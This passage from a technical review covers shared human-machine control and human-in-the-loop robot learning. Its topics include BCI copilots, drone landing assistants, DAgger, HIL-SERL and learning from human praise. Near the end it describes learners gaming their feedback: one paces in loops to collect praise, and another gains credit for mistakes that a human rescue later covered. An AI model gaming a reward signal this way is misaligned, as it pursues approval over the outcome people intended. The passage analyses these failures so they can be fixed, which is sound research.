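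The man did less well on a simpler-looking test with one block. He succeeded in 10 of 32 attempts with the copilot and none of 32 without it, according to the trial counts in the supplement to the published paper, *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*. The other three participants succeeded in 63 of 80 attempts with the copilot and 25 of 80 without it. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a later review, gives the man's success rate on the four-block task as 93%. Different rules may explain much of the gap between his results on the two tests. Putting the single block down anywhere ended the attempt, whereas in the four-block task he could pick up a misplaced block and try again.

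The 3.9-fold gain may not carry over to other people with paralysis. The researchers tried the interface for a day with two more people with paraplegia but stopped because the participants' brain signals didn't distinguish the attempted leg movements well enough. The man who stayed in the study could already hit most cursor targets unaided. In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis*, bioengineer Eduardo Fernández called the work a preliminary proof of concept, noting that it involved a single patient and tasks that were not designed to resemble daily life.

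### Landing a drone

In the largest of these studies, *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings*, Backman, Kulić and Chung (2022) asked 28 people to land a real drone on one of nine small platforms, a task that many people fail unaided. The pilots stood about 11 metres from the middle platform, where it is hard to judge how far away a drone is, and floodlights kept them from using the drone's shadow as a guide. Each pilot made ten landings alone and ten with an assistant that didn't know which platform they were aiming for.

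With the assistant, pilots' landing success rose from 51.4% to 98.2%, and landings took about two-thirds as long. The worst assisted pilot succeeded nine times out of ten, while the best unassisted pilot managed eight. Pilots also reported less mental demand, effort and frustration with the assistant. The assistant never flew alone in the study, so the results show augmentation (pilots did better with help than without it) but can't test for synergy (pilot and assistant together doing better than either alone). A machine that knew the target platform might have landed just as reliably without a pilot.

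Backman and colleagues averaged the assistant's command with the pilot's. The same even blend did poorly in simulation for Zhou and colleagues, probably because they used a policy built to work alone. Backman and colleagues trained their assistant with its commands averaged with those of simulated pilots, and it lost reward whenever its command differed from theirs. In the real flights, it did little while the drone was more than about 1.5 metres from the target, and more as the pilot's choice of platform became clear.

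The simulated pilots varied in skill, speed, how abruptly they moved the joystick and how readily they followed the assistant. In a simulated test, an assistant trained with pilots who varied in all four ways landed successfully 96.4% of the time, compared with 81.6% for one trained with a simpler model that left out differences in speed and joystick handling.

### More successes and more crashes

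Unlike the drone study, Reddy and colleagues' earlier experiment with the Lunar Lander game tested the helper without a player. Twelve people each played 30 games alone and 30 with the helper, which executes the good-enough action closest to the player's command. All 12 succeeded more often and crashed less often with the helper. Compared with the helper alone, the player and helper together landed at the right site significantly more often but also crashed significantly more often.

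The same games therefore show synergy when measured by successful landings, but not when measured by crashes. Without a player to indicate the landing site, the helper reached it in only 2.6% of simulated games and crashed in 15.6%, so most games ended in some other way, such as running out of time. A player gives the helper a destination, but trying to land there creates more chances to crash. A few more crashes may be acceptable in a game if they come with many more landings, but they would not be acceptable for a wheelchair near a staircase.

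Four people then flew a real drone, which they had to land on a pad with its camera facing a particular object. Shared control again led to more successes and more crashes than the machine alone. Landing off the pad or flying out of bounds also counted as a crash. Reddy and colleagues describe this evidence as mainly anecdotal because the group was so small.

### Giving up control to save time

Better performance doesn't guarantee that people will like a system. Javdani and colleagues asked 10 people with experience in robotics to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup with a robot arm. Each person used both Javdani and colleagues' method, which helps with all the possible goals at once, and a weaker form of assistance, Dragan and Srinivasa's blending towards a single predicted goal.

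People were significantly faster with the stronger assistance and moved the joysticks less, and they recognized that they were faster. Yet when asked whether they would like to use each system, they gave the weaker one an average of 4.9 out of 7 and the stronger one 4.1. On a separate scale from 1 (prefer the weaker) to 7 (prefer the stronger), the average was 2.9. Neither result was statistically significant, so the study does not show that people preferred either system.

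The comments and joystick records help explain the ratings. One person got faster with practice but still disliked the feeling that the robot had a mind of its own. Some who preferred the stronger assistance began letting the robot do most of the moving and corrected it only when necessary. Those who preferred the weaker assistance often pushed against the robot, which suggests that it was taking a route they wouldn't have chosen. Such a route can annoy users even when the robot is heading for the right cup.

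Experienced users with disabilities may also value control over speed. Zhou and colleagues tested a 40-year-old man with quadriplegia who had used robot arms in many experiments. On the real arm, sharing control cut his times by 15.5% and left his success rate unchanged, but he found teleoperation less work than any of the sharing rules. In simulation, he rated takeover and agreement weighting as less work than teleoperation but still ranked teleoperation first. Zhou and colleagues connect this with a 2017 study by Gopinath, Jain and Argall, in which some of the 17 participants, four of whom had spinal cord injuries, chose to keep control rather than get the best performance. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* cites a similar finding that users of brain-controlled robots preferred more control, even though a highly autonomous system can outperform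 direct control.

By contrast, 24 of the 28 drone pilots agreed that they preferred landing with the assistant, and the other four were neutral. Half of the pilots also agreed that flying alone gave them more freedom, so many noticed that they had less control with the assistant and accepted it. They may have preferred the assistant because it roughly doubled their chance of landing successfully, whereas Javdani and colleagues' users could pick up the objects with either system and mainly saved time. Ordinary users of Zhou and colleagues' arm fit this pattern. They often failed at teleoperation on the real arm, and none of the 13 ranked teleoperation first.

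But this can't be the whole explanation. Javdani and colleagues were surprised by their result because earlier experiments had found that people were more satisfied when they finished sooner, even if they gave up some control.

### Keeping the user's options open

If people object to a robot that acts on its own guess about their goal, a designer can have it help without guessing. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, trained helpers to increase the user's *empowerment*, a measure of how much the user's actions can affect what happens next:

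$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(\vec{a})} I(\vec{a};\, s_T \mid s)$$

Here $\vec{a}$ is a sequence of the user's actions starting in state $s$, and $s_T$ is the state after $T$ steps. $I$ is the mutual information between $\vec{a}$ and $s_T$, which measures how much knowing the actions reduces an observer's uncertainty about the final state. The maximum is taken over all ways of choosing action sequences. When each sequence fully determines the final state, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the user can reach in $T$ steps.

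Suppose someone in a wheelchair can reach four rooms from a hallway. Their empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If a robot opens the doors to four more rooms, their empowerment rises to 3 bits. Opening a second door into a room they can already reach, or a door too narrow for the wheelchair, adds nothing. The robot can therefore pick useful doors without knowing where the person wants to go.

Du and colleagues first compared two kinds of robot helper in a simulation where heavy blocks surrounded a person on a grid and the robot could move the blocks. One robot inferred the person's goal from a list of two, and it always succeeded when the list included the true goal. When the list didn't, the person reached the goal only 55% of the time, because the robot sometimes put a block on it. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the robot no new information to correct its mistake. The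 other robot maximized empowerment and succeeded every time, but the person needed 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 when the first robot's list included the true goal.

Calculating empowerment takes too long for a fast game, so for Lunar Lander the researchers used a rough substitute. From each state, they simulated ten random continuations and measured how widely the final positions varied. They added this measure to the helper's reward as a bonus with a small weight. Twenty people played 50 games with a helper trained this way and 50 with one trained without the bonus. The average success rate was 33% with the bonus and 17% without it. Both conditions included a helper, so the comparison doesn't show how much either helper improved on playing alone.

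It is less clear whether people felt more in control. They rated their control at 4.7 out of 7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it, but the difference was not significant after a correction for the number of questions. Some comments suggested less control, describing a steadier lander that responded less to left and right commands. Keeping options open also conflicts with finishing the task, since landing at one site rules out the others. When the researchers gave the bonus too much weight, the helper overrode the player and hovered.

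### Knowing what the robot is about to do

Users might mind losing some control less if they could tell what the machine was doing. In the drone study, 6 of the 28 pilots complained most about not knowing what the assistant was trying to do, and 6 asked for sounds or visual signals, for example to show when it was acting. But 8 liked its subtlety best, and some hadn't noticed it. Signals could therefore reassure some pilots and irritate others.

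Consistent help may also increase trust. When Backman and colleagues tested an earlier version of the drone system in simulation, the assistant gave uneven help and sometimes acted forcefully on a wrong guess, and pilots were neutral about trusting it. In the later study, 25 of the 28 pilots said its help was consistent, and 24 said they trusted its actions. The task and the assistant had both changed, so it isn't clear how much of the added trust came from consistency. Similarly, one participant in Javdani and colleagues' study came to slightly prefer the stronger assistance after learning how it behaved.

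Neither experiment compared the same assistant with and without a display of its intentions. Chen and colleagues' resisting robot arm, described earlier, signals its intentions by touch. A study of whether such signals help would have to keep the assistance fixed, change only what the user can see or feel, and measure both performance and acceptance.

### Small studies and hard tasks

The drone study had 28 participants, well above the median of 10 in the user studies that Hagenow and colleagues surveyed. A sample of 10 can reveal a large difference in speed but measures preference poorly. If 10 people chose between two systems by tossing a coin, they would split 8 to 2 or more unevenly about 11% of the time. A preference passes the usual 5% significance test only if at least nine of 10 people share it, or at least 20 of 28.

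The participants also differ from many of the intended users. Javdani and colleagues' ten participants all knew robotics, and nine were men. Reddy and colleagues' players were 11 men and one woman, with an average age of 24. The recent arm and brain-interface studies each completed their experiments with only one person with paralysis, and those two people had different disabilities and amounts of experience.

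Some of the largest gains came when unaided control was especially difficult. The drone pilots had few cues to distance, and Zhou and colleagues' ordinary users had to judge depth from a webcam. Remote operators do face these problems, but someone sitting beside a robot arm may have less trouble and so less to gain. When expert users worked in the same room as the real arm, they succeeded in every attempt with teleoperation, compared with an average of 98.3% of attempts with agreement weighting and 93.3% with the even blend.

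Most of the studies also give people little time to adapt. Zhou and colleagues allowed three minutes of practice in each new environment. They gave the man with quadriplegia no training in shared control, although he had extensive experience operating robots directly, so his ranking compares a familiar method with a new one.

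## How does a learner train when a person can take over?

In most of the studies so far, the person's input helped with the current task but didn't change the policy. During training, the learner can also learn from a takeover. The designer has to decide who starts a takeover and what the learner should infer from it.

### Why copying demonstrations isn't enough

A robot that copies demonstrations can go wrong when a small error puts it in a situation that no demonstration covered. Its next movement is then more likely to be wrong too, which takes it further from the demonstrations. Researchers call this *compounding error*.

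Let ε be the chance of a wrong action in a familiar state and T the number of steps in the task. With pure copying, the expected number of wrong actions can grow with the square of the task's length, on the order of T²ε. A training method called DAgger reduces this to the order of Tε, which grows in proportion to the length (Wang and Kantor, 2026, *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*). For T = 100 and ε = 0.01, T²ε is 100 and Tε is 1. The task has only 100 actions, so the bound for copying doesn't rule out getting all of them wrong.

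The square comes from multiplying the chance of a first mistake, at most Tε, by the number of steps that can go wrong afterwards, at most T. Both bounds describe bad cases and leave out constants. If every action after the first mistake is wrong, the chance of being off course by step t is 1 − 0.99ᵗ, which adds up to about 37 wrong actions over 100 steps. A learner that recovers straight after each mistake averages one wrong action. That average applies only if recovery is possible, which it isn't if the first mistake breaks the glass.

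Copying can also fail because the demonstrator relies on memory that the policy doesn't have. A person might wait two seconds for a cup to stop wobbling, but a policy that receives only the latest camera picture has no record of how long it has waited. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines why many robots do better when they carry out several planned actions before taking in new observations. In a simulated furniture-assembly task, switching to a demonstrator that didn't use memory changed the best number of actions between observations much more than reducing compounding error did. Compounding error is the usual explanation, because fewer decisions leave less room for errors to build on one another. The policies learned from at least 200 demonstrations, so compounding error may matter more when demonstrations are scarce.

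### From DAgger to a person at the gate

Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", in 2011. It starts with a policy trained on demonstrations. The robot runs this policy, and an expert supplies the right action for each state the robot reaches. The learner adds these examples to its data, trains again and repeats the process. Its training data therefore include examples of how to recover from its own mistakes, which a competent demonstrator rarely makes.

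In DAgger, the expert and the policy both choose an action at every step, and a weighted coin toss determines which action the robot executes. This works if the expert is a computer program, but *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) argues that it is hard on people. If the toss never selects a driver's actions, the driver is turning a steering wheel that isn't connected to the car. If it selects them some of the time, the car responds to only some of the driver's movements. This feels like a delay, so the driver may overcorrect, and the learner then copies the overcorrections.

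In HG-DAgger ("human-gated DAgger"), a person watches the policy drive, takes the wheel when the car gets into an unsafe position, and keeps it until the car is safe again. The learner adds only the person's actions during these takeovers to its training data.

Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a two-lane road with stationary cars about 30 metres apart, each in a random lane. Copying, DAgger and HG-DAgger all started from the same policy, which had learned from 10,000 recorded actions, and each collected about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, the HG-DAgger policy improved faster and more steadily than the others, judged by how often it left the road or hit a car. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds. By the fifth round, the coin toss selected the person's action only 44% of the time, and they suspect that the apparent delay had begun to make the driver's steering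 worse. They also trained policies on a real car with simulated obstacles. The driver took over by turning the wheel and handed back control by pressing a button.

HG-DAgger is unsuitable where people can't spot danger and react in time. Its corrections may also miss the states where the learner most needs help, because a long takeover can carry the robot far from where its own policy would go. Wang and Kantor address this by creating extra training examples around each recorded correction. They estimate how far the policy tends to stray, shift the recorded states by similar amounts, and add movements that lead back to the person's path. In simulations where a planning program supplied the corrections instead of a person, this outperformed training on the corrections alone and matched the best of several hand-picked noise levels.

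### Asking for help

Someone has to watch an HG-DAgger robot the whole time, which becomes impractical with a large fleet. In robot-gated methods, the system signals for help instead. ThriftyDAgger, for example, does this when a state looks novel or risky. It estimates novelty with a group of policies trained for the same task and risk with a critic.

Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026) point out in *Reward-DAgger* that such measures often depend on the current policy, so engineers have to retrain or recalibrate them as the policy improves. Their gate uses a separate, general-purpose model to estimate from camera images how much of the task is complete, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gate triggers a request for help if this estimate drops sharply or stops rising.

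To detect a drop, the gate calculates the rank correlation between time and the latest progress estimates. The correlation is 1 if the estimates rise at every step and −1 if they fall at every step. Estimates of 0.62, 0.60, 0.45 and 0.30 have a correlation of −1, and so do 0.62, 0.61, 0.60 and 0.59. The second series is probably noise, so the gate also requires the fall to exceed a minimum size. To detect a stall, it uses estimates from a longer period and signals for help if they show no clear upward trend, for example when the hand keeps missing the cup.

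At its best settings, the gate had a balanced accuracy of at least 0.96 on four simulated tasks. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed attempts in which the gate asked for help and the share of successful attempts in which it didn't. No competing gate did as well on all four. Across eight tasks, four of them on a real robot, training with the gate steadily raised the policy's unaided success rate. A second trained policy acted as the expert in the simulations, so only the real-robot tests involved a person.

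Robot gating may bring back some of DAgger's problems. Kelly and colleagues objected to an earlier system that let the learner request demonstrations, because control could again switch back and forth at moments the person hadn't chosen.

### HIL-SERL and its successors

A learner that only imitates cannot tell when the person's corrections are slow or clumsy. Reinforcement learning can improve on those corrections, because the learner also tries its own actions and learns which ones earn a reward. Most recent work builds on or tries to beat *HIL-SERL*, a system published in *Science Robotics* in 2025. In this system, a person supervises a real robot while it practises, and takes over using a small joystick-like controller. The learner gets a reward when the task succeeds.

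HIL-SERL keeps its experience in two stores, called *replay buffers*. One starts with the demonstrations, and the other collects everything that happens during practice. Takeover steps go into both, according to *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026). The system then draws training examples equally from the two buffers. *E2HiL* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method based on the same scheme, describes this procedure step by step.

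Storing takeover steps in both buffers gives them extra weight. Suppose the demonstrations contain 2,000 steps, and the robot then practises for 20,000 steps, 3,000 of them under human control. The demonstration buffer now holds 5,000 steps and the practice buffer 20,000. If each batch takes 128 steps from each buffer, each takeover step is five times as likely to appear as a step the robot took by itself. But the data doesn't mark a takeover as a sign that the robot had been doing badly.

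Several groups trained HIL-SERL on their own robots in 2026 to compare it with new methods, and its results varied widely. In *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* (Wang and Wang, 2026), it reached 100% success at picking up a USB plug and inserting it into a computer after about five hours. In *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), it trained for 81 minutes on average, and its success ranged from 85% on a pressing task to 10% on an assembly task. In *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), its success never exceeded 17% on any of five tasks. Differences in training time, task difficulty and how well each group tuned the system probably explain part of the spread.

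Other successors are meant to save the person's time. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a helper that takes over from the learner. At each step, it predicts the outcome of the learner's action and estimates the value of that outcome. It then adds up how far recent progress has fallen short of the expected rate, giving the shortfall less weight when the task is nearly complete. If the total gets too high, the helper searches a memory of earlier takeovers for a similar situation and steers towards a good state that followed it. The person steps in only when this isn't enough.

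On five tasks, average success rose from 81% with HIL-SERL to 88%, and the share of steps under human control fell from 34.3% to 14.6%. Some of the human work came before the training run, because building the memory and the value estimates required earlier recordings.

UniIntervene's helper learned its rules beforehand and didn't change them as the policy improved. Lin and colleagues replaced it with one that learns during training when to let the policy act, when to steer it back towards a demonstrated path and when to run a routine built from programmed movements. Either kind of assistance incurs a small penalty. Even with the penalty, a helper that is always better than a beginner could keep control for too long, so the system regularly sets aside periods when the policy has to act unaided, and lengthens them if the policy does well.

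The table compares HIL-SERL with each group's new method. Wang and Wang's figures are for the USB task, and the others are averages over five tasks.

| Tests by | Success, HIL-SERL | Success, new method | Human-controlled steps, HIL-SERL | Human-controlled steps, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues (*UniIntervene*) | 81% | 88% | 34.3% | 14.6% |
| Lin and colleagues | 83.7% | 89.7% | 54.0% | 0.8% |
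| Liu and colleagues | 58.0% | 82.5% | 47.1% | 32.3% |
| Luo and colleagues | 5.0% | 96.3% | – | – |
| Wang and Wang | 100% | 99% | – | – |

Wang and Wang's method was no more successful than HIL-SERL but took only 30 minutes. They started timing their method later than they did HIL-SERL, which somewhat exaggerates the difference in time. Luo and colleagues' method reached 90% success in 18 to 63 minutes, depending on the task.

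New methods tend to do best in tests run by their inventors. UniIntervene succeeded in 88 of 100 attempts and the method it was compared with in 81, a difference that could easily be luck. When Lin and colleagues, who work in the same laboratory, compared the two methods on a partly different set of tasks, both averaged 83.7%. The saving in human effort held up better, with people controlling 18.8% of steps under UniIntervene and 54.0% under the other method. In its own paper, E2HiL had 24.9% higher success than earlier methods and 9.3% fewer interventions. In Wang and Wang's tests, it did worse than HIL-SERL on all three tasks, including a simulated assembly task where its success rate was 10% and HIL-SERL's was 100%.

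### What people do when they take over

Researchers often test these methods with simulated supervisors, which are commonly programmed to step in whenever the robot's current action is bad. Teegavarapu and colleagues checked whether people do the same. They had eight people with teleoperation experience each supervise a simulated arm on three tasks while it trained with HIL-SERL. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 steps, about 40,000 of them under human control. To judge the actions, the researchers separately trained a reference policy and critic for each task.

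People took over after the value of the robot's situation had levelled off or fallen over the preceding steps. The robot's current action was about as good at those moments as when people left it alone.

Their corrections were far from perfect. The researchers estimated how many steps each action would leave until the goal and divided this by the number for the best action. This ratio averaged 1.91 for demonstrations and 3.16 for corrections. If the best action would leave 20 steps, a ratio of 3.16 means 63 steps. In 30% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal than when the person stepped in. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant.

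These scores may be too harsh, because the reference critic evaluates everyone using what it learned from its own way of doing the task. The final policies often took different actions from those their human supervisors would have chosen, even though both succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time. For example, a policy might grasp an object from the left when its supervisor would grasp it from the right. The supervisor can't see which side the policy is heading for, and a correction towards the other side may interfere with learning even if that grasp would work.

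Teegavarapu and colleagues then built a simulated supervisor that measures the robot's progress over nine steps. If progress falls below a threshold, the supervisor takes over with a probability of about 0.6. The best-fitting threshold was negative (−0.158), so the robot has to lose ground before the supervisor takes over. This model identified 61% of the moments when people took over, compared with 45% for the bad-action rule and 8% for random guessing. Most of the moments it picked were false alarms, since people took over at only 17.5% of them, but the bad-action rule did worse, at 11%.

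The choice of simulated supervisor affected which algorithm seemed best. Four people supervised six algorithms on two tasks, in 48 runs. The progress-based supervisor ranked the algorithms in the same order as the people did. The bad-action rule favoured HG-DAgger and made HIL-SERL look worse, while random takeovers made HIL-SERL look better. The human ranking depends on only four people and put Q-OIL, the researchers' own algorithm, first, but the result still casts doubt on comparisons that used only a bad-action rule. Similarly, in the Lunar Lander experiments, a helper trained with one simulated pilot was useless to another.

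Takeovers can be even clumsier on complicated robots. In *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics, people used motion capture and a headset to take control of a humanoid with dexterous hands. Even skilled operators often hesitated or pulled the hand back while they adjusted to the robot's pose. A policy trained with HG-DAgger copied these movements along with the useful ones, and it did worse than one trained on demonstrations alone at both wiping a whiteboard and putting bread in a toaster.

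A learner can give less weight to corrections as it improves. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains the policy to move towards the person's action and away from the action it replaced. This pull is stronger when the critic rates the person's action further above the policy's current choice, so it weakens as the policy improves. *GAINS* (2026) accounts for inconsistency between takeovers. Its critic estimates the whole range of possible returns instead of the average, and during practice the learner favours actions whose worst outcomes are least bad. On two real tasks, the trained robot finished in fewer steps than the human demonstrators.

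### When a rescue makes a mistake look good

Suppose the robot arm drifts towards a glass. The user notices, takes the joystick and delivers the cup, and the learner receives its reward. The recording shows the drift followed by success, so if the critic credits the drift for that success, the policy learns to drift towards the glass.

In the example below, a reward of 1 loses 5% of its value with each step of delay. When the arm drifts, the user always rescues it, and the rescue succeeds in three steps. Without a rescue, the arm would hit the glass. The correct action leads to success in three steps 60% of the time, without the user's help.

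| Action | What happens in training | Value in training | Value without a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift towards the glass | Rescue, then success | 0.95³ = 0.857 | 0 |
| Go round the glass | Unaided success 60% of the time | 0.6 × 0.95³ = 0.514 | 0.514 |

Training leads the learner to choose the drift over the correct action. The critic's value estimates are accurate as long as the user is there to help, but the policy is supposed to work alone. Discounting fixes this only if rescues are slow. In this example, a rescue would have to take at least 13 steps before the correct action had the higher estimate.

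The example assumes that the user doesn't rescue the 40% of correct starts that later fail. This could happen if a slow drift is easy to notice but a cup slips from the gripper too quickly to catch. If the user rescued every failure just as fast, the two actions would look about equally good to the learner.

How much credit the drift gets depends on how the critic is trained. Training it to predict the total reward that followed each action gives the drift full credit for the rescue. HIL-SERL instead trains its critic to predict the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the policy's own next action. If the critic correctly predicted that this action would hit the glass, the drift would get no credit. But the successful recordings near the glass mostly show the user's actions, so the critic may have little evidence about how bad the policy's action would be. Liu and colleagues argue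 that the mistakes that made the rescue necessary therefore still get credit for the eventual success.

Wang and Wang chose the first option because they wanted the learner to benefit from takeovers quickly. Their policy compares its own action with a recorded one and imitates whichever the critic rates higher. Luo and colleagues point out that a later rescue can inflate the value of earlier mistakes under this scheme. Wang and Wang's method still learned the USB task in a tenth of the time HIL-SERL needed, so this problem evidently didn't prevent learning there. They haven't yet reported a test that changes only the critic, so it isn't clear whether their choice helped or the method succeeded despite it.

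**Q-OIL's two critics.** Q-OIL gives the learner a small bonus, $b$, for each takeover step, to encourage it to explore where people have steered it. With a single critic, this would make the rescue problem worse. If $b$ is 0.1 and a rescue lasts three steps, the bonuses add 0.1 × (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³), or 0.27, to the value of the drift that came before. Teegavarapu and colleagues prevent this by training two critics towards different targets:

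$$y_{\text{task}} = r + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s', a') \qquad\qquad y_{\text{opt}} = r + b + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s', a')$$

Here $r$ is the task reward, $\gamma$ is the discount, $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the policy's action there. The bonus $b$ is zero outside takeovers. The policy learns from the optimistic critic, $Q_{\text{opt}}$, but both critics use the task critic to estimate the value of $a'$ in $s'$. The bonus therefore affects only the value of the takeover step and doesn't spread to earlier steps.

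In simulation, success with a single critic fell as the bonus grew, but with two critics it stayed stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5. On a real two-armed robot that had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, Q-OIL succeeded in 50% of 30 attempts, while an otherwise similar method without the bonus never succeeded. Using two critics prevents the drift from getting credit from the bonus, but it doesn't remove any credit the drift gets from the task reward, such as the 0.857 in the example.

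**Ignoring rescued stretches.** *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the record of who was in control to assign credit and blame. If a person took over during an attempt, only what the policy did after the last takeover gets credit or blame for the result. The drift in the example gets neither, and the correct action keeps its 60% success rate. The learner still imitates what the person did during the takeover. The drawback is that the learner can't learn anything about the policy's chances of success from an attempt the person finishes.

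On three two-armed tasks, including zipping a pencil pouch and packing a bag of snacks, this method raised the success rate from 36%, 44% and 12% to 92%, 88% and 38% after several rounds of training. With equal training in the first round, it did better than the alternatives on every task. Those alternatives also differed in how they chose which actions to imitate, so the results don't show how much the credit rule contributed.

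Liu and colleagues try to find the stretch of bad behavior before a takeover and lower its value. They train a model on demonstrations to estimate progress, then look for a point before the takeover where progress started to fall. They also compare the critic's ratings of the person's first correction and the action the policy would have taken instead. If the critic gives the policy's action 0.80 and the person's 0.65, it is overrating the policy's action by at least 0.15. The system then subtracts up to 0.15 from the critic's training targets for the bad stretch, with the largest reduction at the end.

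If the critic already rates the person's action higher than the learner's, however, the system subtracts nothing. The drift into a bad position could then keep credit it doesn't deserve, because the critic can rate the escape correctly and still overrate the actions that made it necessary.

Luo and colleagues use a simpler rule that avoids this gap. For up to ten of the policy's actions before each takeover, the critic learns to rate them below what a reference policy would have done. The reference policy learns from demonstrations and from takeovers that ended in success, so its estimates aren't inflated by policy mistakes that a person corrected. The rule marks down all the selected actions, even though some may have been harmless. Without this guidance for the critic, success at threading two cables into their slots fell from 95% to 47%. The guidance also sets a minimum value for the reference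 actions, so marking down the policy's actions may account for only part of the drop.

**Treating a rescue as a failure.** ROVE gives a reward of −500 when the robot fails by itself and −1 for most other steps. If a person takes over, it also gives −500 at the point where the person stops fumbling and starts to make steady progress. The steps before that point, including the person's hesitation, therefore lead to the same penalty as a failure, while the recovery can still earn a good score.

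The penalty also applies to useful actions early in the attempt. To compensate, ROVE's critic gives more weight to the better outcomes that followed similar states, so a good start that sometimes leads to unaided success can keep a high value. Over three rounds of practice and takeovers, the humanoid's success rate rose from 45% to 80% at wiping the whiteboard and from 57% to 87% at loading the toaster.

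## How does a learner respond to a person who judges or stops it?

When a person takes over, they show the learner what to do instead. Pressing "good", "bad" or "stop" conveys much less, so the designer has to decide how the learner should interpret it. That decision affects whether the learner comes to seek the outcome the person wanted, seek the person's approval, or avoid being stopped.

### Predicting the trainer's approval

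A learner can treat praise as a measure of how much the trainer likes an action. TAMER, a method that Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, trains a model to predict the trainer's approval of each action in each state. The learner then takes the action with the highest predicted approval. If a user presses "good" when a robot arm turns away from a glass and "bad" when it moves toward the glass, the arm learns to turn away by itself.

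People usually respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the action they are judging, so TAMER divides each feedback signal among the actions taken 0.2 to 0.8 seconds before it. For a robot arm that moves ten times a second, one signal covers about six movements.

In *Deep TAMER* (2017), nine people each trained a learner to play a bowling video game. They practised giving feedback for ten minutes and then trained a fresh learner for 15. All nine learners matched or beat their trainers' average scores. People can often recognize a good throw that they couldn't make themselves, so a learner trained to get their approval can become more skilful than they are. But each trainer's average came from only two games, so it is a rough measure of skill.

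TAMER considers only the approval for the next action, not any that might come later. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, point out that other methods for learning from human feedback also gave later rewards unusually little weight. Most multiplied a reward by between 0.7 and 0.9 for each step of delay, whereas learners with a programmed reward rarely use less than 0.9.

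### When praise rewards pacing

Suppose a trainer wants a virtual dog to enter a house and gives it 1 for each step towards the door and 0 for each step away. When the dog is one step from the door, entering earns 1 and ends the session. Stepping back earns 0, but the dog can then earn 1 by stepping forward, and it can repeat this forever. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, pacing back and forth is worth γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ/(1 − γ²).

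| γ | Value of entering | Value of pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 4.74 |

Pacing becomes the better choice once γ passes about 0.62. TAMER in effect sets γ to 0, so its dog goes in.

A trainer could stop a learner from going in loops for praise by praising only the final step, or by punishing each step away enough to cancel the praise for coming back, but most people do neither. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) reports a study in which 39 people trained dogs to reach a house along a path without entering the garden. People could respond with anything from a mild electric shock, scored as −1, to treats, scored as +1. Each person judged single moves by different dogs, and the researchers added up that person's scores for six moves that would take a dog round in a loop. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people.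 Most of them expected dogs to take future rewards into account, since 92% said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all.

People may have missed the loop because they were judging isolated moves. In a second experiment, 37 people therefore each trained one dog over eight simulated days, and on the last day it walked the whole loop. This time, 24 of the 37 gave the loop a positive total. People also gave less praise for correct steps as the dog improved. In later experiments, some people trained learners that adapted to their feedback. Ho, Cushman and colleagues concluded in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* that people strongly tend to use praise to communicate that an action was correct, even when the learner treats it as a reward to collect.

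Knox and Stone found the same problem in a maze of 30 squares, where 86.6% of trainers created a loop with positive total reward. The learners reached the goal less reliably as the discount factor γ approached 1. Knox and Stone then changed the task so that a learner that reached the goal returned to the start and kept collecting reward instead of finishing. If the door is three steps from the start, the learner now gets a reward of 1 on every step by entering it repeatedly but only on every other step by pacing, so the loop is no longer worthwhile.

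With this change, learners did well even at a γ of 0.99. Some evidence suggested they had also learned where the goal was, which would help if something blocked the usual route. By contrast, a TAMER learner learns only which moves the trainer approves of. The change worked less well when the learner mainly updated its values for squares near its current position, as many standard reinforcement learning methods do.

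### Praise that depends on past behaviour

TAMER assumes that a trainer's opinion of an action doesn't depend on how the learner has been behaving. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) with another virtual dog, which had to reach a goal quickly without crossing some green squares. They told people that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and the dog behaved that way in its first two runs. On the third run, every dog did the same thing, avoiding the green squares but taking a detour.

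People praised or criticized the first step of the detour depending on what the dog had done before. On a scale from −50 to 50, those who had been training a bad dog gave the step an average of +9.8, those with an alright dog −18.3, and those with a good dog −10.8.

MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH to learn from this kind of feedback. It treats the trainer's signal as an estimate of the action's *advantage*:

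$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the current policy $\pi$, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the value of following the current policy from state $s$. Suppose crossing the green squares is worth 2, the detour 6 and the best route 10. For a dog that always crosses the green squares, the detour has an advantage of 6 − 2, or +4. For a dog that always takes the best route, the detour's advantage is 6 − 10, or −4. The best route's advantage falls to 0 once the dog always takes it, so the trainer can gradually stop praising the dog for taking it.

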